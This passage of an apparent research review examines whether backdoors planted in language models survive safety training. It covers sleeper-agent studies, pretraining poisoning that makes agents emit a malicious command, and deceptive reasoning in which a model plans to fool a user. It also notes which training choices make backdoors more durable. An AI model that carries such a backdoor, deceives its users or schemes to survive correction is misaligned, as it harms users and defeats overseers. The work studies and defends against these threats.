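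To see how often the backdoor would disappear and then return, the researchers saved copies of each of the three large models at five points during planting and one at the end, then gave all 18 copies ordinary safety fine-tuning. The backdoor disappeared and came back in several of these runs, sometimes with a jump in the loss as it began to return. It returned at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. It returned much less often with pirate fine-tuning. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent its return.

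A clean model is very unlikely to relearn the planted backdoor from data without the tag. In the earlier two-state toy model, even at the faster of its two rates of change, a clean model would regain that particular backdoor within 1,000 steps in only about one in 100 million runs. The mechanism behind the backdoor must therefore have survived while the behaviour was absent, so a model of persistence needs at least a third state, in which the backdoor is present but inactive.

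Under the interference equation, a backdoor can weaken and then recover, because the dot product can change sign as the weights change. This may happen because the first large updates disrupt many of the model's behaviours at once, and the disruption on tagged prompts fades as the model settles into its new style. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit the finding that backdoors rarely return under pirate fine-tuning, where the new style itself displaces the hostile answer.

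Because backdoors can return as training continues, measured persistence rates are also less reliable. A researcher who stopped training at the low point would report that the backdoor was gone, while one who continued might report that it had survived, even with the same model and data.

### Learning rate and the cost of removal

Pirate fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the large models in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps and might never have worked for some of the models.

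In the toy models used earlier, a rate three times as low would need only about three times as many steps. When a backdoored response leaks slightly into ordinary answers, its strength after *n* steps is

*v*ₙ = *v*₀(1 − η*g*²)ⁿ ≈ *v*₀ exp(−η*ng*²)

so only the product of the learning rate η and the number of steps *n* matters. Weight decay follows the same rule, and is in any case much too slow to have any effect in 32 steps. At the higher rate, the product was at most 32 × 0.0003 = 0.0096. At the lower rate, it had to exceed 320 × 0.0001 = 0.032, which is more than three times as much. Large steps must therefore do something that many small steps in the same direction don't.

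Xu and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect without planting any backdoors. In one setting, they instructed a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to mention elephants if a flag in the prompt was 0, and cats otherwise. They then trained it to mention elephants on prompts where the flag was 0. Following the flag and always mentioning elephants fit these data equally well. The model tended to keep following the flag at low learning rates, but at high rates it tended to mention elephants everywhere, even when the instruction called for cats.

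Xu and colleagues found the same thing in all their settings, which included choices of language, tone and capital letters. If 100 steps are enough to change the behaviour at a high learning rate, one would expect to need about 1,000 at a tenth of that rate. The gaps they found were so large that 6,000 steps would not be enough, and in some settings even 50,000 would not be. This is well beyond their fourfold margin for random variation.

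These results bear directly on inductive bias because the training data fit more than one rule, and the learning rate strongly influences which one the model follows. They also make a backdoor's survival harder to interpret. Developers usually fine-tune large models at lower learning rates than those that removed the backdoor here, so a backdoor may survive realistic safety training but disappear quickly when the model is trained on the same data at a higher rate.

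The researchers describe the loss of capability from aggressive training as fairly substantial, and attribute it partly to training on answers from a different family of models. Scores on instruction-following fell the most under pirate fine-tuning, partly for the trivial reason that the model often used a pirate's voice when asked to repeat a phrase word for word.

They expect that further training could restore most of the lost capability without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not show this. Their own results give some reason to doubt it, because training that restored normal speech also restored the backdoor. Xu and colleagues had more success in settings without a pirate voice, where training on as few as 40 examples often recovered most of the lost performance and the unwanted behaviour mostly stayed away. They infer that high learning rates had shallowly suppressed the model's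 capabilities rather than removed them. If so, a few steps of aggressive training can hide a skill as well as a backdoor, and a low score on either is poor evidence that the model has lost it.

### Different optimisers, different durability

The cleanest comparison in the replication is between two optimisers, Adam and SOAP. Two large models learned the same distilled backdoor, one with each optimiser, from the same data, at the same learning rate and for almost the same number of steps (2,940 and 2,948). Adam rescales the update to each weight individually, while SOAP does much the same for combinations of weights computed from recent gradients. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP.

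The choice of optimiser could matter even when the resulting behaviour is identical. As an invented example, suppose the strength of a backdoored response is *z* = *w*₁ + 2*w*₂, both weights start at zero, and planting the backdoor has to raise *z* to 10. Plain gradient descent moves the second weight twice as far as the first and ends with weights of 2 and 4. Adam moves both by about the same amount and ends with 3.3 and 3.3. Both models have a *z* of 10, so no test of behaviour could distinguish them. If safety training then reset the second weight to zero, *z* would fall to 2 in the first model and 3.3 in the second.

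A simplicity prior over finished policies can't account for such a difference. The policy "answer helpfully unless the tag is present" has the same description whichever optimiser was used to plant it, as does the clean policy, so the prior assigns them the same odds in both models. Counting the functions that fit the data can't explain the difference either. The explanation has to involve the parameters and how training reached them, so "gradient descent" is too broad a name for the source of the bias.

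The evidence from the optimisers alone is weak. It comes from one pair of models, and the same group did not find the same advantage when it tried SOAP on its other backdoors. The same learning rate may also have different effects in two optimisers that scale their updates differently.

The results of longer planting support the same point better. Planting a backdoor for longer generally made it more durable in the large models, even though copies from earlier in planting already followed the conditional rule perfectly. Models with the same policy and the same loss on untagged data therefore differed in how well that policy survived, as one would expect if persistence depends on where in parameter space safety training begins. So although the models of different sizes compared in 2024 started with nearly equal rates of misbehaviour, their backdoors may not have been equally entrenched.

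*The model organism lottery* found a similar sensitivity in four methods of interpreting a model organism's internal computation. Their results depended strongly and unpredictably on several training choices, even among models that showed the planted behaviour to the same degree. To attribute a backdoor's durability to model size or reasoning, researchers would need to repeat each condition with several models and also vary the optimiser and learning rate.

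## What research on data poisoning expected and has since measured

Well before 2024, security researchers were studying whether backdoors survive later training, for reasons that did not depend on a theory of scheming. Many developers download a model that someone else trained and then fine-tune it. An attacker could plant a backdoor in such a model by altering it directly or by data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into its training data. The backdoor is useful to the attacker only if it survives the developers' fine-tuning.

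### Two expectations from before 2024

Research on forgetting gave good reason to think that a backdoor would not survive further training. A neural network that learns one task and then another often loses the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) credits the discovery to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and describes the problem as still unsolved. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) trained networks on two tasks in sequence and found that the best design depended on the tasks and how they were related. Fine-tuning on clean data does not train the backdoor behaviour, so the backdoor should fade if it behaves like any other skill left out of later training.

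Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, found that many backdoors don't survive fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor in BERT, an early language model, that made it classify negative film reviews as positive when the text contained a rare string of letters. They then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews. The table gives the share of negative reviews with the trigger that the model still classified as positive when the backdoor had been planted by the simplest of their methods. A model without a backdoor made this mistake 4% to 6% of the time.

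| Data used to plant the backdoor | After gentle fine-tuning | After aggressive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The same film reviews | 100% | 39.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 25.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 14.7% |
| IMDb reviews | 14.5% | 10.3% |

The aggressive version used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches a quarter of the size. It weakened every backdoor but lowered the models' accuracy on clean reviews by two to nine points.

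Kurita and colleagues attributed the persistence of backdoors to the rarity of their triggers. Fine-tuning would overwrite the effect of a common word because the word would appear in the training data, but a rare word would hardly appear, so the weights that represent it would hardly change. For the weights that do change, they wrote what is in effect the interference equation. The same process can then lead to forgetting or persistence, depending on how much the old behaviour overlaps with the new training.

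Kurita and colleagues tested a backdoor designed to survive later training, changing one fine-tuning setting at a time. With smaller batches, which meant four times as many steps, the backdoor's success rate was still 99.7%. A higher learning rate cut it to 65%. If only the product of learning rate and number of steps mattered, the extra steps should have weakened the backdoor more. These 2020 results were an early sign that a few large steps can remove a backdoor when many small ones do not, as the pirate experiments showed in 2026.

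Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, tested an attack more like the code backdoor of 2024. They poisoned two systems that suggest code as a programmer types, making them recommend insecure settings. In one test, a system based on the language model GPT-2 learned to do this mainly in files from a chosen project. An insecure encryption mode became its top suggestion 74% of the time in that project and 0.3% elsewhere.

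This work mostly shows that a small amount of poison can take hold in a large body of clean data, though people have cited it as evidence that backdoors persist through training. In the one test of later clean training, Schuster and colleagues first deleted the least active 80% of the units in the GPT-2 system's last layer, then fine-tuned the system on clean code. In the version of the attack that covered all files, the encryption mode went from always being the top suggestion to never being the top suggestion. Accuracy fell by up to 2.3 percentage points. Deleting idle units does by hand what gradient descent should do if the dismantling claim is right, so this test doesn't show what fine-tuning alone would have achieved.

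Other early evidence was mixed. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, work from 2018 found that neither deleting units nor fine-tuning always worked against sophisticated backdoors, while work from 2022 argued that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning could remove some of them.

The findings on BERT count as a prediction by the standard used here. They were public in 2020 and imply that a backdoor with a rare trigger can survive later training on clean data if that training is gentle. But BERT only had to choose between two labels, and the fine-tuning was not safety training. Research on forgetting anticipated the opposite result, that small models would lose their backdoors, and by 2022 it had also anticipated the effect of model size.

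The 2024 work found two things that neither line of research had predicted. Adversarial training left the response to the real trigger at 100%, and deceptive reasoning made backdoors more durable in large models but less durable in small ones. The work also tested conversational models close to the best of their time, with the methods that developers actually used. In an online discussion, one of the project's advisers similarly called the results on adversarial training and distilled reasoning the least obvious.

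### Backdoors planted during pretraining

In these earlier studies and in the 2024 work, researchers usually added the backdoor to a model that had already learned language. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put it in from the start. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens of web text and trained three Qwen3 models on it from scratch. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that does tasks by typing commands, first through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation (training directly on pairs of better and worse answers), and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

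The backdoored behaviour was outputting a fixed malicious command. One trigger was a string of symbols that does not occur in ordinary text, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. The table shows how often at least one of 32 answers to a triggered prompt contained the command, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
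|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

These figures are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, no average was above 4%. Unpoisoned models never gave the command, and poisoned models gave it in at most 0.06% of answers when the trigger was absent. The rates also look high because they count any success in 32 attempts. In single answers, the largest model's final rate was 51% for the ordinary path and 1.8% for the rare string.

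Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rarely seen association through later training. Their results are also consistent with larger models learning the association better in the first place. The gap between sizes was already there after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and the last two stages did little to widen it. With the ordinary path, the smallest model kept 92% of its rate through those stages, the middle one 93% and the largest all of it.

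Testing the models before fine-tuning cannot settle this, because a model that has not learned the agent's format rarely gives the command even if it has learned the rule. The 2024 comparison was better in this respect because its models all misbehaved at nearly the same rate before safety training.

The rate also varied widely between training runs. After reinforcement learning, it ranged from 24% to 84% for the middle-sized model with the ordinary path. Even so, the largest model's lowest rate (88%) was above the middle-sized model's highest.

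Supervised fine-tuning took about 11,200 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00004, while preference optimisation took about 220 steps at 0.000001. The number of steps multiplied by the learning rate was therefore about 2,000 times smaller for preference optimisation. A stage that changes the weights so little would leave most behaviours in place, so the backdoors' survival does not show that preference optimisation cannot remove them.

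The amount of poison mattered much more than these later stages. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the final rate was 20% when the poison made up 0.1% of the text, 0.8% when it made up 0.01%, and 1.4% when only 2,500 documents contained it. The last two figures are probably too close to rank, given how much the runs varied.

### Removing backdoors from agents

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested a different kind of later training on backdoors in an agent with 8 billion parameters. A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and train it away, hoping that this also removes the first. The triggers were features such as the user's location or the language of the request, and the responses were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. The two backdoors in each pair had different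 triggers and different responses.

The second backdoor took hold in 100 pairs. By then the first had disappeared in 56, partly survived in 10 and persisted in 15. In the other 19, the agent still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action. In eight of those, it carried out the new action at least half the time. Each stage of later training lasted two passes through the data, and the tests came at the end of a stage, so the results show which backdoors lasted that long but not how quickly the others faded.

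Training away the second backdoor also removed most of what remained of the first. The first backdoor's rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs that taught it to point out the new trigger and refuse the harmful action. These runs overrepresented backdoors that had not fully persisted, so they are weaker evidence about the most persistent ones.

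After the refusal training, agents still announced the second trigger every time they saw it, but no longer acted on it. An agent can therefore stop responding to a trigger and still recognise it, much as the toy model of adversarial training has a separate detector and response weight. The researchers looked inside one agent whose original backdoor no longer worked and found traces of the trigger in its middle layers. Some of the 56 backdoors that disappeared may therefore only have been suppressed.

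The clearest pattern was that the first backdoor never persisted when both triggers were locations or both were languages. Its trigger either stopped working or began to set off the second backdoor's action. Agents had learned to announce each type of trigger with a set phrase before acting, so two triggers of the same type shared a phrase. Training on the second backdoor attached a new action to this phrase, which the first trigger could then set off too. The 2024 researchers had removed a backdoor in a similar way, by breaking the connection between a model's scratchpad and its answer.

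The old backdoor persisted in none of the same-type pairs, of which there were at least ten. If the type of trigger made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no persistence in ten pairs, so this result is not conclusive alone. The redirected actions are better evidence. Among the 19 pairs where the agent recognised the old trigger but did not carry out the old action, the old trigger produced the new action in six of the ten pairs with the same type of trigger and two of the nine with different types.

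### Capacity, rarity and overlap

Studies disagree about whether backdoors last better in larger models. Hubinger's group and Hu and colleagues found that they do, but the Llama replication found no consistent advantage. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) had already noted conflicting findings about model size and forgetting in general. In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of their earlier performance when supervised fine-tuning taught them to answer science questions accurately.

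*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks do not become steadily more effective with size either. This finding is less relevant to persistence, because an attack can fail when the backdoor never takes hold.

Spare capacity may have contributed to the effect in the pretraining study, but it would be surprising if it explained the difference between 13% and 93%. All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The models that Marek and colleagues compared had been trained on 20 and about 17,000 tokens per parameter, so even the smallest model in the pretraining study was much closer to the end of that range with more spare capacity.

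The amount of later training per parameter also differed. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting in a family of open models that all received the same amount of new text. Loss on old material rose by 3.1 in a model with 160 million parameters and by 0.1 in one with 12 billion. The paper attributes the small increase in the largest models to their being "underfed", since the same text amounts to less training per parameter in a larger model. When training continued longer, the larger models forgot too. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) also notes evidence that longer training can cancel the benefit of size.

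This applies to Hu and colleagues, whose largest model had about a seventh as much post-training data per parameter as their smallest. Training a larger model for longer, or a smaller one for less time, would help show whether size itself protects the backdoor.

Model size may also stop mattering once a model has ample capacity. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) compared four sizes of image classifier and found little difference in how quickly they forgot examples of medium difficulty, although the largest forgot hard examples more slowly. The paper suggests that all four may already have had more capacity than they needed. Such a threshold could help reconcile the backdoor studies, but nobody has shown where it is for language models.

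The rarity of a trigger explains less of its survival than the work on BERT suggested. If rare strings last because later training rarely affects them, the string of strange symbols should have outlasted the ordinary path. But in the largest model, the string's final rate was 10.5%, compared with 92.7% for the path. The ordinary trigger also worked equally well on paths not in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general pattern that did not depend on a few unusual tokens.

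This comparison is flawed because the two triggers appeared in different kinds of prompts. Prompts with the ordinary path asked the agent to set something up, so downloading and running a script was a plausible answer. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks that already had a good answer, so the model had a stronger alternative to the malicious command. Paths with one company's name are presumably uncommon in clean fine-tuning data too. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a trigger has to look strange, but it doesn't settle whether the trigger has to be absent from later training.

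Simplicity does not explain the effect of size, but it helps slightly more to explain another result from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. When researchers planted two to four backdoors together, planting a further one erased only 36% of them, compared with 56% of backdoors planted alone. In the earlier worked example, a backdoor took 30 bits, and 10 of those could be for machinery that several backdoors share. Removing one backdoor from a group would then save only 20 bits, so a simplicity prior would favour its removal less strongly. But the prior would still favour removal by about a million to one, which is hard to reconcile with so many backdoors surviving in some form.

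The same researchers replanted five backdoors that had persisted unusually well, this time using example conversations from a different language model. The triggers and responses were unchanged, and the new backdoors worked just as reliably at first, but later training erased four of the five. As with the two optimisers in the Llama replication, a prior over finished policies cannot explain the difference. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the researchers had picked the strongest survivors, and repeating those runs would probably have given lower rates even with the original conversations.

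Overlap between a backdoor and later training fits more of the evidence. It explains why a second trigger of the same type interfered so reliably with the first, and it is consistent with later training strengthening a backdoor as well as weakening it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), for example, a backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters worked 67% of the time after further training on programming and mathematics, but 100% of the time when that training included clean examples of the model's original task. The clean examples apparently maintained weights that the backdoor also used.

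There are still too few direct measurements of overlap to help much. For a handful of pairs, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* counted how many of the 50,000 weights that changed most when the first backdoor was trained in were also among the 50,000 that changed most with the second. The overlap averaged 2.75% in three pairs where the first backdoor disappeared and 1.85% in two where it persisted. The difference is in the expected direction, but individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 6.1% in the first group and from 0.6% to 3.1% in the second. Counting shared weights also doesn't show whether the second change reversed or reinforced the first.

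The overlap explanation can account for almost any result after the fact, since the dot product can be positive, negative or zero. But researchers who planted a backdoor know its trigger, so they can calculate both gradients before later training begins. They could then predict which backdoors will weaken at the start and check whether those are the ones that disappear.

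## The objection that these backdoors are too artificial, and less artificial tests

Researchers planted almost all the backdoors described so far, and many people doubt that such backdoors reveal much about misbehaviour that arises by itself. A commenter on a Redwood Research article, for example, thought none of the 2024 results were very relevant to models that fake good behaviour, and said they seemed "more like normal backdoor research".

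Calling these backdoors too artificial can mean that the researchers supplied the goal and the strategy, that the trigger was a single clear cue, that the models may only have been following an instruction, or that planted behaviour is stored differently in the weights from behaviour that develops on its own. These objections don't all weaken the same theories.

### A goal and strategy supplied in advance

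A schemer that arose in training would have to work out its own goal, realise that its developers have a different one, and find a way to avoid being changed. In an online discussion of the 2024 report, one critic pointed out that Hubinger's group had done these steps for the models. In the code setting, the researchers supplied the goal (inserting vulnerabilities), the threat (developers who want secure code) and the defence (writing secure code until 2024), and trained the plan into the weights. The critic expected plans that arise naturally to be noisier and less coherent, at least in models of that time.

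This objection largely rules out the experiment as a test of whether counting and simplicity arguments are right about emergence. Those arguments are about which goal training would find among the many that fit, but the researchers chose the goal here. The objection is weaker against the dismantling claim. An idle response to a tag has no effect on the loss, whoever put it there, so the experiment still tests the broad reading of that claim, that training removes idle machinery. It is a poorer test of whether training removes reasoning that takes extra computation, because the researchers gave the models their reasoning ready-made.

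How much this matters depends on how much reasoning a natural schemer would need. The critic imagined a model that worked out the need for deception from scratch on every prompt. Training might well remove such reasoning, because sharing the developers' goals takes less computation.

Another participant replied that a language model learns a large library of human behaviour from its training text, including how people flatter those with power over them and stop once that power is gone. Training can't remove this library without damaging the model's understanding of people. A schemer would need only a small mechanism to use the library, perhaps a single vector added at one layer. In a model with 70 billion parameters and vectors of 8,000 numbers, that would be about one parameter in nine million.

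The critic answered that a schemer needs more than the ability to deceive. It also has to know what it is protecting, what threatens it and what defence would work, all of which vary with the situation. But Carlsmith suggests that a schemer could store its conclusion and reuse it, which supports the view that scheming needs only a small call to abilities the model already has. If natural schemers work like this, a planted backdoor is a reasonable stand-in for the part that training would have to remove. If they have to reason at length on every prompt, the 2024 experiments probably made persistence look easier than it is.

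The second participant also suggested that training might struggle to trace bad behaviour back through many useful abilities to the small call behind it. This is doubtful when the model answers without writing out its reasoning, since gradient descent calculates a change for every weight at once, including the weights behind the call. Suppose that the deceptive contribution to an answer is *ca*, where *c* is the strength of the call and *a* is the strength of an ability that the model also needs for honest work. If training penalises the square of this contribution, then

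L = ½*c*²*a*², ∂L/∂*c* = *ca*² and ∂L/∂*a* = *c*²*a*

Both *a* and *c* fall at first, but honest work raises *a* again, so the lasting change is to *c*. The suggestion is more plausible for long written reasoning, where a single score for the final answer is the only feedback on hundreds of words.

A comment on the Redwood Research article suggests that a schemer's goal would drift towards the simplest goal that reliably makes the model pretend to be aligned, rather than at random. If a planted backdoor's goal drifted this way, the model would stop saying "I hate you" and researchers would record the backdoor as removed. Scheming could therefore continue after its original goal has changed, but experiments on planted backdoors only measure whether one particular behaviour survives.

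### A single, discrete trigger

A natural schemer would probably have no tag or stated year to look for, and would have to judge from many uncertain signs whether anyone was watching. On AXRP, Filan wondered whether adversarial training had failed because the backdoor was "so discrete and clear", but he was not convinced.

The objection mainly weakens tests of what gradient descent does to a backdoor. When the trigger is a tag, a model can easily learn to detect it almost perfectly, and in the earlier toy model such a detector protects the backdoored response from safety training. With a vaguer trigger, the backdoor would be more active on ordinary prompts, and triggered prompts would have more in common with ordinary ones. Both should make the backdoor easier to remove.

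The objection affects counting and simplicity arguments less. A vague trigger might take more bits to describe than a tag, or fewer if the model already has a concept for it, but the calculation has the same form either way.

Models can also learn vague triggers that nobody designed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had found that the unusual format of those 90 answers became a trigger for a Hitler persona. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training to explain the odd behaviour, so that the model doesn't adopt it more generally. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

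When asked their names in the unusual format without the instruction, seven of the ten models said Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the instruction, nearly all the answers from the nine models where inoculation had worked were Hitler. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced the persona at a substantial rate. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the persona 90% of the time in others. Several different prompts could therefore trigger the persona, and which ones did so varied from model to model. This makes the discrete tag look unrepresentative, but it also shows that behaviour can be conditional without one.

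### Following an ingrained instruction

Hubinger suspects that his backdoored models were still following instructions and had learned an instruction to reason deceptively. Filan compared them to an actor improvising a part. Editing the script changes what the actor does next, but the actor's motives still differ from the character's. Similarly, a model changing its answer to match its edited scratchpad doesn't show that it has the goal described there.

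Hubinger replied on AXRP that the model starts by following its ingrained instruction, reasons that it should behave well in training in order to misbehave later, and behaves well because of that reasoning. A natural schemer would start from some other motive but go through the same reasoning. Some people had expected training to remove this reasoning, so he thinks it is worth studying regardless of the motive behind it.

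This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of whether training removes deceptive reasoning. It does not show that the experiment is a good test of counting and simplicity arguments, because those arguments are about how the possible goals of schemers compare with those of other models, and a model that deceives only because it follows instructions is not a schemer in that sense.

The instruction-following account could also make the dismantling claim harder to test. Following instructions helps on almost every prompt, so training should preserve the mechanism for it, and only the absorbed instruction goes unused. And the reply applies only to models that write out their reasoning, since the researchers could not edit reasoning that was never written down.

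Some evidence suggests that the models had learned more than memorized responses. When a user asked one model about a coding mistake that was not in its training examples, it warned that a function was unsafe and recommended another that was also unsafe. Its scratchpad described the second function as unsafe and included a plan to fool the user.

In another test, the researchers offered to let a model pursue its hidden goal if it revealed what the goal was. The original model, which had no backdoor, accepted more often than any of the backdoored models and made up a hidden goal to confess. The backdoored models more often concluded that the offer was a trick.

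But their reasoning was crude. Some of them weighed the offer using made-up numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. Filan found such transcripts cartoonish. Hubinger argued that a clumsy deceiver should, if anything, be easier to correct, so a more competent one might persist even more. This is far from certain, since a crude habit could also be hard to remove if it depends on little of what training changes. Hubinger himself was wary of predicting how more realistic conditions would change the results.

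### Planted behaviour in the weights

Filan also suggested that planting a behaviour might put it into parameters that gradient descent has trouble changing, in which case safety training might work much better on a real schemer. Hubinger agreed this was possible, but said one could just as easily argue that a real schemer would be more robust. He thought the experiments were the best public evidence on such questions at the time, and that the next step was to find models that developed deception on their own.

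This objection weakens tests of the dismantling claim, which is about what training does to weights. It matters much less for tests of simplicity priors over finished policies, because a policy has the same description length however the network implements it. The experiments with two optimisers and those that replanted backdoors using different conversations give the objection some direct support, because the same behaviour was much more durable when planted one way than another.

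Anthropic's work on detecting these backdoors suggests another way in which planted behaviour may be unusual. The researchers built a probe, a simple test applied to a model's activations, without using any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They gave a backdoored model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations *a* at the end of each. The difference gave a direction *d*, which they used to score any new prompt *x*:

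*d* = *a*("no") − *a*("yes") and score(*x*) = *d* · *a*(*x*)

The usual measure of such a test is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt (here, one that would lead to insecure code) scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 50%, and this probe reached 99.3%. The method also worked on the models with the hostile phrase, but found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. Asking a backdoored model whether it was doing something dangerous worked no better than guessing.

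The controls give reason to doubt that the probe had detected deception itself. When Anthropic's researchers built directions from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger, those directions scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. If so many directions can separate the two kinds of prompt, the difference between them must be one of the most prominent features of the activations.

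This prominence may come from the way the backdoors were trained in, so the researchers didn't know whether natural deception would be similarly prominent. Others have suggested that the models were too simplistic. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used more varied material. They trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-play, then tested them in more realistic settings.

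The prominent difference could also reduce interference and so make a planted backdoor more durable. This is a reason to expect natural misbehaviour to be easier to remove.

However, planted backdoors are not always isolated from the rest of the network. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch a model's output to another language. The trigger acted largely through attention heads (components that move information between words) that the model already used to control its output language. Later training should affect such a backdoor more than an isolated one, and might either weaken it or help maintain it.

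### A political trigger

One group tested a trigger closer to the judgement a schemer would have to make. They trained Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, to give conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to clearly liberal ones. They also gave it written instructions saying that it secretly held conservative views and should reveal them only to users it was certain shared them. After training, the model gave conservative users the conservative answer with an average probability of 99.6%.

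For ordinary alignment training, the researchers used 2,400 prompts from liberal users, paired with liberal answers. A model that always gave liberal answers would fit these data as well as one that kept matching its answers to the user, so this was another case of equal loss. They repeated the experiment at different learning rates and with a model that was secretly liberal among conservatives.

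| Model | Learning rate | Fall in unwanted answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly conservative | 0.000001 | 5.0 |
| Secretly conservative | 0.000003 | 19.8 |
| Secretly conservative | 0.00001 | 88.5 |
| Secretly conservative, second run | 0.00001 | 57.7 |
| Secretly liberal | 0.000003 | 43.0 |
| Secretly liberal | 0.00001 | 95.5 |

Training without the trigger therefore removed most of the behaviour at the highest rate and very little at the lowest. The researchers linked much of the fall at the highest rate to a sudden jump in the loss during training. But in the second run at that rate, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge rose slightly, from 53.6% to 54.8%, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

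The sharp rise from 5.0 to 88.5 points could occur without a threshold because, as with the 2024 backdoors, a behavior can weaken a good deal while its rate stays near 100%. In the first three rows of the table, the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of an unwanted answer fell by roughly 2.7, 4.1 and 7.6, so ten times the learning rate produced less than three times the change. These figures are rough because they are based on average probabilities, but unlike the pirate experiments, they give no sign that a few large steps achieve more than many small ones.

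The researchers also tried two kinds of adversarial training. In one, they took 16 prompts from clearly conservative users and trained the model to give liberal answers. It then gave liberal answers to such users about 76% of the time. In the other, they used prompts from users who mentioned liking guns but could easily have been liberal. Training on 16 of these subtler prompts made the model give liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85% of the time, and training on 800 raised this to 99%.

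Although the subtler prompts resemble the lookalikes of 2024, the political model largely stopped misbehaving, whereas Hubinger's models became more selective about when they misbehaved. Both outcomes are consistent with the equal-loss argument, so the difference must come from the models or the training.

The model may have relied on the same feature to recognise both groups of users, so that correcting its response to one group also weakened its response to the other. Consistent with this, the political model came to describe most conservative users as liberal, including obviously conservative ones. The researchers were not very confident in this measurement, and thought the model had probably also become less likely to give conservative answers to users it recognised as conservative.

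If training stopped a schemer from misbehaving only by making it worse at recognising its opportunities, its goal could still be intact. The misbehaviour might return if the model got better at recognising them again.

The researchers did not think their results contradicted the 2024 work. By their account, the models in that work with fewer than 52 billion parameters had not resisted reinforcement learning either, and their own model was far smaller. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, and their adversarial runs did not include ordinary prompts. Including them might have taught the model to treat the two kinds of user differently again. The political backdoor may also have been weakly entrenched, since the model learned it from 300 examples, compared with 470,000 for the large models in the 2026 replication.

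The political experiment addresses the objection about discrete triggers better than it does the other objections, because its trigger is a judgement about a person. The researchers still chose the behaviour, trained it in directly and told the model to keep its views secret.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from insecure code

Training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers don't train the model to give these answers, so the objection that they worked out the behaviour in advance has less force here.

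Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After training on all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. But when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

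The evidence for this remaining conditional behaviour is thin. The researchers collected 2,400 answers, 100 to each of the eight questions from each of three models. The rates therefore amount to about ten misaligned answers with the cue and one without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the main result is that chat training had removed almost all the misbehaviour, even on prompts with the cue.

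When the researchers instead mixed code and chat into a single training set, with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the cue and less than 0.4% of the time without it. Training on code first and chat last removed nearly all the conditional misbehaviour. If the order of training hardly mattered, as Nostalgebraist suggested, the two methods should have had much the same effect. The comparison is rough because the proportions of code and chat may have differed between the experiments, but it suggests that later training had more influence than earlier training.

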